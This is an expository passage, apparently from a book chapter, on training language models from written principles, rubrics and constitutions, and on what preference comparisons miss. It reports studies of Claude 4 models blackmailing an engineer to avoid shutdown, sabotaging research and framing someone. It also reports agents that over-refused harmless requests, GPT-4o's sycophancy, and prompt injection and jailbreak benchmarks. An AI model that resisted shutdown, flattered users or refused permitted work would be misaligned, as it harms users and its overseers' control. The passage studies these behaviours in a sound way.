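The gain over preference labels is largest when the reward model receives a principle chosen for each category of test question. On JudgeBench, using the same principle for every question removes most of the gain. The Bradley-Terry model receives no principle, so part of the gain comes from information supplied at test time. Wang and colleagues report using the principle that best describes each category, but they used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. It's hard to see how that describes reasoning,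 and the scores may have influenced the choice. With a smaller base model of 8 billion parameters, the advantage over Bradley-Terry was only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

Being able to choose the principle is still valuable. A developer who wants shorter answers can use this reward model to score conciseness without retraining it, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow. On PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labelled pairs that tests qualities such as clarity and avoiding repetition, the yes-or-no model scored 91.6% and the Bradley-Terry model 89.5%. The Bradley-Terry model had evidently learned a good deal about these qualities from preference labels that didn't name them.

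Wang and colleagues then trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, with GRPO. The reward model judged the policy's responses to each prompt against a principle drawn from the comments on that prompt. This principle was not in the policy's input. On Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini, the policy's score rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley-Terry model instead raised it to 47.5%. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the principle-based reward model and fell to 67.4 with the Bradley-Terry model.

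This gap is larger than the one between the reward models, but it could come from the principles, the yes-or-no model's reasoning, or both. In this experiment, the yes-or-no model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model produced a score directly. Training the reasoning model took 512 node-hours, compared with 30 for the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues also used a yes-or-no model that doesn't reason to train a policy, but it was a different policy with no Bradley-Terry baseline, so that run doesn't separate the two possible causes.

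### Testing criteria by predicting comments

The experts who read BlenderBot 2's comments had no way to test whether their criteria were right. A natural test is whether the criteria predict what people will criticize next. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to build a rubric from inline comments, which reviewers attach to passages in a draft.

A language model reads the training comments and writes an initial rubric. It then receives a passage that an expert has commented on and uses the rubric to predict the comment, noting which criteria it applied. A judge model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the expert's concern and level of detail. A further language model call revises the rubric based on the mismatches. It might add a missing concern, split a criterion that is too broad or merge two that overlap. After ten rounds,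 Yoshida and colleagues keep the version that best predicts the comments on validation documents.

Each criterion includes examples, the conditions under which it applies, and its boundaries with neighbouring criteria. This is a sensible precaution against overgeneralization. A criterion for the search assistant could specify that exact error messages should be copied into the search box but ordinary questions should not.

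The rubric for reviews of research proposals grew from five criteria to nine during revision. The initial version covered missing citations and vague research questions. The added criteria included one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for a proposal's strengths. All the comments came from one reviewer, so the rubric describes that person's standards, not a consensus.

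Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 with the final one. Giving the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric produced an average of 3.97, so general criteria were more useful on average than a few relevant examples.

Most of the benefit appeared in tasks with artificial comments. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had generated the comments from an existing rubric, so the method only had to recover rules that were certain to be there. On one of these, a cybersecurity task, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. The gains were much smaller for comments that people wrote. The score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays. Using only the three similar comments gave 8.39 on the essays. Real reviewers may follow less consistent rules, or their comments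 may depend more on the particular passage.

Yoshida and colleagues also had a language model revise deliberately poor documents in six of the artificial tasks. After three rounds, the documents satisfied on average 3.41 more items of the reference rubric when the model revised without a rubric, 4.03 more with the initial rubric, and 4.30 more with the final rubric. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without a rubric, as with BlenderBot 2's refinements. The rubrics in these experiments appeared only in prompts, so whether they would also make good training signals remains untested.

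### Principles that a model proposes itself

When there are no comments, a model can propose the criteria. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) starts from prompts with a good reference response, which in its preference datasets is the response that won the comparison. The policy writes a first attempt, y1. If y1 differs enough from the reference, the policy is given both and proposes a principle z, such as "Empathy and Compassion", that would bring y1 closer to the reference. It then critiques y1 against the principle and writes a refinement, y2, without seeing the reference again.

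The policy tries 16 principles for each prompt. The method keeps the one whose refinement overlaps most in wording with the reference, provided that it overlaps more than the first attempt did. The policy then trains on the loss

−log π(z, y2 | x, y1)

so it learns to name a suitable principle as well as to apply it. Ramji and colleagues repeat the whole process four times, using 50,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 new ones in each later round.

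One baseline trains on the refined responses but leaves out the principles. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests.

| Policy | Before training | Refinements only | Refinements and principles | Refinements and clustered principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
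| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the refinements, which added 4.9 to 7.4 points. Stating the principle added another 1.6 to 2.8. This comparison separates the effect of stating a principle from the effect of better text, but the method used principles to produce the refinements in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't measure everything the principles contributed. Training directly on the reference responses brought no improvement, so rewriting the policy's own attempts was worthwhile. Further rounds eventually stopped helping, and Llama and Granite both scored lower on AlpacaEval after the fourth round than after the third.

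The last column concerns the scope of the principles. The policy proposed thousands of principles, each for a single response. Ramji and colleagues clustered them and replaced each one with the most central principle in its cluster, leaving 29 for Llama, 35 for Granite and 49 for Qwen. Performance hardly changed, and for two of the models it rose slightly. However, the replacement changed only the principles' wording in the training data. Each refined response still followed the original, more specific principle, so it may have kept the benefit of the specific advice. The result therefore doesn't establish that a few general criteria are as good as thousands of specific ones.

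The lists need human review and are short enough for a person to check. Many entries are sensible but vague variations on clarity. Some are too narrow for a general list, such as an entry in Granite's list about emphasizing a pet's natural habitat. Llama's list also includes giving "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information isn't available, which could encourage the model to make things up. The method keeps principles that make responses look more like the reference, and a confident guess may do that whether or not it is true. Ramji and colleagues recommend that people review the principles after each round of discovery.

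## The case for training on a written description of behaviour

Someone who already knows how a system should behave can write it down instead of waiting for comments. Typing a sentence that bans emojis from emails to a boss takes a few seconds. Teaching the same rule with preference labels would require pairs of such emails that differ in their emojis, and other pairs showing that emojis are fine elsewhere. A language model can already read the sentence and act on it, so the remaining task is to make it do so reliably, and only where the sentence applies.

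The easiest approach is to put the sentence in every prompt. Stephan and colleagues object that the prompt then grows with each new instruction, so each response takes more compute, and that it becomes harder to work out which instructions apply to a given request. Training the behaviour into the weights avoids the long prompt, but the model must still learn where each instruction applies.

### Moving an instruction from the prompt into the weights

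Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt made a model more helpful and polite, but it took up part of the model's limited input and required extra computation at every use. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt consisted of fourteen conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They wanted the model to treat other text as if the conversations were in its input, whereas fine-tuning on the conversations would have taught it to write more text like them.

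Their solution uses the original model, with the prompt, as a teacher for a copy that doesn't see the prompt. For a policy that answers a user's request x, with an instruction z, the loss is

KL( π_0(y | x, z) ‖ π(y | x) )

where π_0 is the original model. Suppose the search assistant writes a keyword query 80% of the time when its prompt contains the instruction to use keywords, and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If copying the question is the only alternative, the loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53. It reaches zero when the assistant writes keyword queries 80% of the time without the instruction. The remaining 20% are the teacher's own lapses, which the student learns as well.

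Computing this loss over whole responses is impractical, so trainers often sample a response y from the teacher and minimize −log π(y | x), the same loss as for refinements. Its average over the teacher's responses equals the KL loss plus a constant, so both losses have the same optimum.

Snell, Klein and Zhong generalized the method in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), where distilling one fixed prompt is a special case. They also distilled detailed task instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning. In every version, the model's interpretation of the text replaces a grader, so the student learns any misinterpretation, as it does with refinements.

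### From a list of principles to a constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. As Fortune (2026) describes it, a model uses written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so the developer relies less on human feedback. The model can also rank responses by how well they follow the principles, which turns the principles into preference labels.

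In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Processing that much text with every request would take a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* states that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data. The constitution explains the reasons for desired behaviour more than it lists rules, on the theory that reasons will help the model in situations the rules don't cover.

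Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is broad, but it applies only to general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

A model can memorize such a document without following it. Before Anthropic published its document, a user persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a text that Anthropic then confirmed it had used in training. The recitation showed that the model had memorized the text, but not whether it behaved accordingly. Most of what Anthropic has published on how such training affects behaviour is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

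In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models were known to sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Starting from this failure, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar temptations, which they call honeypots, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted them. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

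| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 22% |
| Responses to honeypots that a language model judge approved | 15% |
| The same, written with an extra instruction that was absent in training | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | About 1% |

The second row uses scalar feedback on single responses, since the judge keeps or discards each one. Selecting responses by the score of Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for ordinary training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations. The third row is context distillation. The best instruction was to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The judge had filtered these responses too, so the assistant did the right thing in both rows, but with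 the instruction it more often explained its ethical reasons.

This is evidence for a written description, although the two methods differ in both form and scope. An instruction changes what the model writes, while a filter can only select from responses it already writes. The experiment doesn't show whether a written comment on each response would have done as well as one general instruction.

Training on situations so similar to the test can also leave a model prone to misbehaving elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on this dataset matched the result in the last row with 3 million tokens instead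 of 85 million, and produced a model that did better on a broader set of automated tests.

In the final step of building this dataset, Claude was shown the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the advice. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The constitution can't account for all of the improvement, because the first draft already came from a model with guidance from the constitution in its prompt. Rewriting the advice without the document would have shown how much of the improvement came from just making a second attempt.

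Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's contents less well from question-and-answer versions of the documents. The improvement from training on the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character in the text. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

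### Turning one sentence into preference pairs

Anthropic's constitution is relevant to almost everything Claude does, but the sentence about emojis applies to very few requests. Stephan and colleagues designed C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) for such narrow feedback. One of their examples is "For specific Python coding questions, respond with only a code snippet." C3PO generates training prompts to which the feedback applies and others to which it doesn't.

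| Prompts | Example | What the policy learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | A revised response that follows the feedback |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Its original response |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Its original response |

GPT-4 first proposes categories of prompts to which the feedback could apply. Within each category, it writes some prompts where the feedback applies and others where it only seems to. Prompts unrelated to the feedback come from a public dataset.

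For each in-scope prompt, the policy writes an ordinary response, y⁻. It then receives that response with the feedback and writes a revision, y⁺. C3PO labels the revision as the winner without anyone comparing the two. For the other prompts, it records the policy's original responses. The policy then trains on the combined loss

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

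L_DPO is the DPO loss on the drafts and revisions. L_SFT is −log π(y | x) on the original responses, so it keeps the policy close to its original behaviour. Stephan and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.2 and found that both weights had to be above zero. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the feedback and reduced overgeneralization only slightly further.

Written feedback can therefore supply the data for preference training. The pairs contain no information about the user's wishes beyond what was in her sentence. Everything else in them comes from what the two models have learned such a sentence usually means. A trainer can also add pairs that the user has labelled herself, for cases where the models were wrong about what she wanted.

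### What the synthetic pairs teach

The revision is always labelled as the preferred response, so the labels contain none of the random grader errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Stephan and colleagues show that the model can still fit.

Let π⁻ be the distribution that produces the drafts and π⁺ the one that produces the revisions, both for the same prompt, and assume that each draft and revision are independent. Someone shuffles a pair and shows the two responses, a and b. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is the revision, and so the winner, is

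p(a preferred to b) = π⁺(a) π⁻(b) / [π⁺(a) π⁻(b) + π⁺(b) π⁻(a)]

Dividing the top and bottom by π⁺(a) π⁻(b) gives

p(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + [π⁺(b)/π⁻(b)] / [π⁺(a)/π⁻(a)])

This is σ(r(a) − r(b)), the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward

r(y) = log(π⁺(y) / π⁻(y))

A response gets a high reward if the feedback makes it more probable. If the feedback doesn't change its probability, the reward is zero, no matter how good the response is.

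The optimal policy follows from the formula for penalized reward, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The policy starts as the model that wrote the drafts, so π_ref is π⁻, and

π* ∝ π⁻ · (π⁺/π⁻)^(1/β) = (π⁺)^(1/β) · (π⁻)^(1 − 1/β)

Suppose 90% of the draft emails and 30% of the revised emails contain emojis. If we treat "emojis" and "no emojis" as the only two possible responses, then π⁻ = (0.9, 0.1) and π⁺ = (0.3, 0.7). With β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.3²/0.9 = 0.1 for emojis and 0.7²/0.1 = 4.9 for no emojis. Dividing each by their sum, 5, gives (0.02, 0.98). The optimal policy therefore uses emojis in 2% of emails, compared with 30% of the revisions.

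Context distillation would have left emojis in 30% of responses, the same figure the formula gives for β = 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the drafts, and β = 2 gives 66%. When β is below 1, training exaggerates the difference between drafts and revisions, so the policy can follow the feedback more consistently than its teacher did.

This training also exaggerates accidental differences between original and revised responses, just as reinforcement learning magnifies graders' slight preferences. Stephan and colleagues used β = 0.1, so if revising multiplies the odds of some unrelated feature by 1.2, the optimal policy multiplies them by about 6. Accidental differences are likely because the model writing the revisions is prompted for an "amazing high-quality response" as well as one that follows the feedback. But the policy is trained for only one pass over a modest dataset, so it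 probably stops well short of this optimum.

The assumption of independence is false for C3PO, since each revision is an edit of a particular draft. The probability that a is the revision then depends on how likely a is as an edit of b, which separate rewards for a and b generally cannot express. Stephan and colleagues confirmed the formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, but they sampled the two sides of each pair independently. The derivation is therefore a guide to what the method favours, but it may not describe the trained policy exactly.

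### Following the feedback where it doesn't apply

The main objection to training on general statements is overgeneralization. A user who bans emojis from emails to her boss may find that they disappear from birthday messages too. Stephan and colleagues tested this with 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in some contexts. They wrote half of the pieces themselves and used GPT-4 to generate the rest. They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on each piece.

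Adherence measures how much better the new responses follow the feedback than the original model's responses on in-scope prompts, and ranges from −1 to 1. Unwanted change is the average absolute value of the same difference on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so zero is best. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus unwanted change.

| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
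|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation plus original responses outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

A model that ignored the feedback would score 0.5 overall, so most of these methods are only slightly better than doing nothing, and DPO alone is worse. Overgeneralization also occurs without training. The change was large even when the feedback was simply in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant.

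Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30% compared with prompting. The reduction appears larger in the table's averages, which fall from 0.50 with prompting to 0.15 with C3PO, or by 70%. But C3PO followed the feedback less well than prompting did, so the choice between them depends on how much each kind of error matters. The overall score weights the two equally, and prompting would score higher only if adherence counted about three times as much as avoiding overgeneralization.

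The fairest comparison for the preference loss is context distillation with the same protection outside the scope. The two methods caused similar unwanted change, but C3PO's adherence was 0.56, compared with 0.37 for context distillation. Both learned from the same feedback and revisions, and C3PO also used the drafts as examples of what to avoid, which evidently helped. Without the protection, training on the contrast between drafts and revisions was harmful. DPO alone followed the feedback less well even on in-scope prompts, perhaps because training without the protection damaged the policy's responses generally.

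When Stephan and colleagues tried a stricter kind of protection, making the policy match the original model's full probability distribution outside the scope instead of only its sampled responses, adherence inside the scope fell considerably. Combining pieces of feedback was more successful. They trained small sets of additional weights for two pieces separately and added the sets together. Across ten such pairs, adherence and unwanted change stayed almost the same. Ten pairs are little evidence of what would happen with fifty instructions at once, some of which might conflict.

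One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4 generated the near-scope prompts for both training and testing, and also scored most of the responses. C3PO may therefore have learned GPT-4's boundary for the feedback, which may differ from the user's. For example, someone who bans emojis from emails to her boss might also want none in emails to her boss's boss, but neither her feedback nor the test would show that. The experiment also measures unwanted change only in the behaviour named in the feedback, so it can't detect whether emails became duller or less accurate.

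### Training against described failures

A description can also state what a model does wrong without saying how to fix it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave such descriptions to research agents built from Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, devised a training method and tried it on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor. The study covers ten failures, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

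The agents' briefing defined each failure as a behaviour. For hallucination, a model answering from a document must assert only what the source supports and must not abandon a correct verdict under pressure. The briefing also named the three to five benchmarks that would score the result. Each score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new model closed. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

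For every failure, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. But the study can't show how much the descriptions contributed, because every agent had one. It does show that a description is little help when the score is too narrow. One team of agents had only one benchmark to improve for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

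The agents also encountered overgeneralization, and they found a remedy much like C3PO's near-scope prompts. The deception benchmarks test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it or includes a false statement. A model trained to ignore the added text and state its belief will also ignore legitimate requests at the end of a prompt, such as a word limit. The winning method for deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true. The model learned to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so only the statement's truth could guide its response. This method closed 82% of the gap. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 55% used matched pairs of some kind, and 63% included a term or extra data to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

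These precautions didn't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues measured how well each model followed checkable instructions, such as a required format, before and after training. The score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, which is why the methods passed the check for lost capabilities. But if training had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. Several results shared a target model, so the true probability is somewhat higher.

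Refusals show the trade-off most clearly. In a week-long run, the agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model against written descriptions of ten failures at once. One language model improvised conversations to provoke the failures, and another scored the results against a rubric. A separate check rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed this one. The best version to pass scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best rejected version scored 48.0. Refusing more was the easiest way to satisfy the descriptions, and only the check on harmless requests kept that behaviour out of the result.

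Chen and colleagues also had an agent create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, again using scores from such conversations. With about 2,400 examples, the model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues contrast the number of examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used to train Tülu 3, an open model, and the over 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat. This contrast makes the new method look more efficient than it is. The early version had already trained on some alignment data, and the preference data for the other two models had to improve their responses in general, not just correct ten known failures. The agent also tested more than 50 training sets before settling on one, and the 2,400 examples don't include the feedback from those tests.

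## Which errors a comparison of two responses cannot show

The ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their research agents already had names and benchmarks. Preference labels are most useful for faults that have neither, because training on enough labels can correct a fault that nobody has noticed. But this works only if some pairs contain exactly one faulty response, the fault is visible in a single response, and graders dislike it.

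Preference labels cannot reveal an error, even in principle, if a million more comparisons of the same kind would carry no information about it. Other errors would eventually show up with more comparisons, so whether labels reveal them in practice depends on the cost of collecting enough.

| Error | Example | Would more comparisons reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses share the fault | Nearly every search query copies the user's question. | Yes, unless every query copies it |
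| The fault lies in the distribution | Every request for a dinner idea gets the same soup. | No |
| Graders like the fault | The assistant praises each question before answering it. | No, unless other people judge it, or judge it later |
| One component spoils the final answer | A copied question brings up poor search results. | Yes, if each answer has its own search, but slowly |

### Faults that both responses share

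Suppose graders dislike queries that copy the question. Let q be a query's quality in every other respect, c the penalty for copying, and f a marker that is 1 for a copied question and 0 otherwise. The difference in reward between two queries is

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = (q1 − q2) − c(f1 − f2)

If both queries copy the question, f1 − f2 is zero and the penalty for copying cancels. The Bradley-Terry probability is then the same however much graders dislike copying.

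If each response has the fault independently with probability p, the share of pairs with exactly one faulty response is 2p(1 − p). For a fault in 95% of responses, this is 9.5% of pairs, so collecting the 384 informative pairs from the earlier calculation takes about 4,000 labels. For a fault in 99.9% of responses, it is 0.2% of pairs, which takes about 192,000 labels. If every response has the fault, no number of labels is enough. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a fault in 95% of responses is as hard to detect as one in 5%, although the more common fault does far more damage.

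Assuming independence can also overstate the share of informative pairs, because the same policy writes both responses to the same prompt. If the fault's rate varies between prompts with variance V, the share falls to 2[p(1 − p) − V]. For example, suppose half of all questions are medical, and the assistant always copies those and never copies the others. The overall rate p is then 50%, V is 0.25, and no pair is informative.

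Taking the second response from another model helps reveal a fault only if that model lacks it. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) gave the same poem requests to models from several developers. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 with "Cold steel walls confine". A grader can prefer one of these poems, but that preference can't show that both openings are stale.

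Scoring each response separately can show an error that all the responses share. If a grader gives 2 out of 5 to every query that copies the question, the developer can see the fault in the average score. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score, so if every query in a group copies the question, the penalty cancels, as it does when two responses are compared.

A written comment such as "These all copy the question, use keywords" is useful here because a language model can follow it to write the query that the policy never produces. C3PO's pairs of drafts and revisions provide this contrast between the policy's query and a better one. A person who typed a good query would also provide it, without naming the fault.

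### Requirements on the whole distribution

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) distinguishes pointwise constraints, which apply to each output (e.g. every text is about sport), from distributional constraints, which apply to the outputs as a whole (e.g. half of them mention a woman). Its test case was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies the model wrote were about women.

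No single biography contains the error. A grader comparing a woman's biography with a man's has no reason to prefer either, so over many pairs she will choose each about half the time. The estimated difference in reward is then zero, and training leaves the share at 7.4%.

Khalifa and colleagues look for the distribution p that meets the constraint while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the original model a. With φ(x) equal to 1 for a woman's biography and 0 for a man's, the solution is

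p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(λ φ(x))

This has the same form as the optimal policy for a penalized reward, π_ref · exp(r/β). A reward on single responses can therefore enforce a distributional constraint. To do so, it has to include a bonus of βλ for each biography of a woman.

The difficulty is finding λ. The original odds of a woman's biography are 0.074/0.926 ≈ 0.08, so an even split requires exp(λ) to be 12.5. That makes λ about 2.5 and, with β = 0.1, the bonus about 0.25. To produce this bonus, graders would have to choose the woman's biography 56% of the time. If they chose it 60% of the time, the optimal policy would write about women in 82% of biographies. If the original share had been 30%, they would have needed to choose it 52% of the time for an even split. Graders comparing two biographies cannot aim for the right percentage, because it depends on β and on how often the model already writes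 about women.

Khalifa and colleagues find λ by sampling a large batch of texts from the original model, weighting each text by exp(λφ), and adjusting λ until the weighted share of women is close to the target. They then train the policy to imitate p, weighting each sampled text by how much more likely it is under p than under the model that produced it.

About 36% of the trained policy's biographies were about women, short of the 50% target. In another run with four constraints, biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and those of artists from about 10% to 32%, against targets of 40% for both. The shares for business and sport ended close to their targets of 10%. The distribution defined by λ already meets the constraints, so the shortfall comes mainly from the difficulty of training a policy to match it.

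The 7.4% figure is scalar feedback, but it covers the whole system. Preference labels lack that scope here, and a count can supply it without a written comment. Written feedback is useful earlier, when someone has to decide that the subjects' sex matters and that half is the right share.

Single comparisons also cannot show inconsistent refusals. Suppose two users ask for the maximum dose of the same painkiller in different words, and the assistant answers one and refuses the other. If graders would accept either an answer or a refusal, neither response is wrong by itself. The inconsistency is between responses to two different prompts, but a preference label only compares responses to the same prompt. Once a developer decides that the assistant should always answer such questions, graders can check each response separately and enforce the rule with ordinary labels.

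### Loss of diversity

A model that gives everyone the same good answer also has a fault in its distribution of outputs. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the baseline model was trained using PPO with a KL penalty, and a classifier rewarded it for very positive text. Of 10,000 texts it generated, 4,418 were the same message thanking readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second text. Both satisfied the classifier. Collapse of this sort is "not visible to any per-output quality metric" (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026). A language model acting as a judge can detect some of it, but only if developers ask it about variety and show it many outputs.

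*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every output the reference policy can produce. But that probability can be tiny. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.5 higher, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer 99.3% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes the policy towards one answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which again makes the reward depend on the whole distribution.

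In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured when Olmo 3 loses output diversity. Olmo 3 is an open model family with published versions from each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The losses below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

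| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Other stages of training can also reduce diversity, sometimes more than preference training does. Think lost most of its diversity while imitating responses from just two other models, before it saw any preference pairs. Some of the loss was also desirable because it reduced the variety of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

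Their results for stories show most clearly that comparisons can miss a loss of variety. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and those from Think and Instruct to about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge probably chose the better story in each pair. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

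Judging whether outputs are too similar requires a standard for how varied they should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses the diversity of the target texts as its standard and finds that models can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and dataset. Other work has had more trouble finding a standard. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

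Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to different requests. They found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas in answer to the same prompt had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would use it in answer to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

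Matthews and Hamilton made a rough comparison between 1.1 million poems they generated with 16 models and a collection of 1,442 published poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of content words made up 46–62% of all occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in the published poems. They warn that the published collection is far smaller and covers different forms and subjects. Size alone could explain part of the gap, because a larger collection has a larger vocabulary, so its top 1% contains more words.

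A distributional fault can also be a habit that readers enjoy the first time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and other creatures in its metaphors. One goblin in an answer was "harmless, even charming". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check because a safety researcher had noticed them a few times and asked for them to be counted. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

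### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Comparisons can also miss a fault that is obvious in a single response, because people may like the fault. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably amplified the shift. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that isolates the effect of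 the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it.

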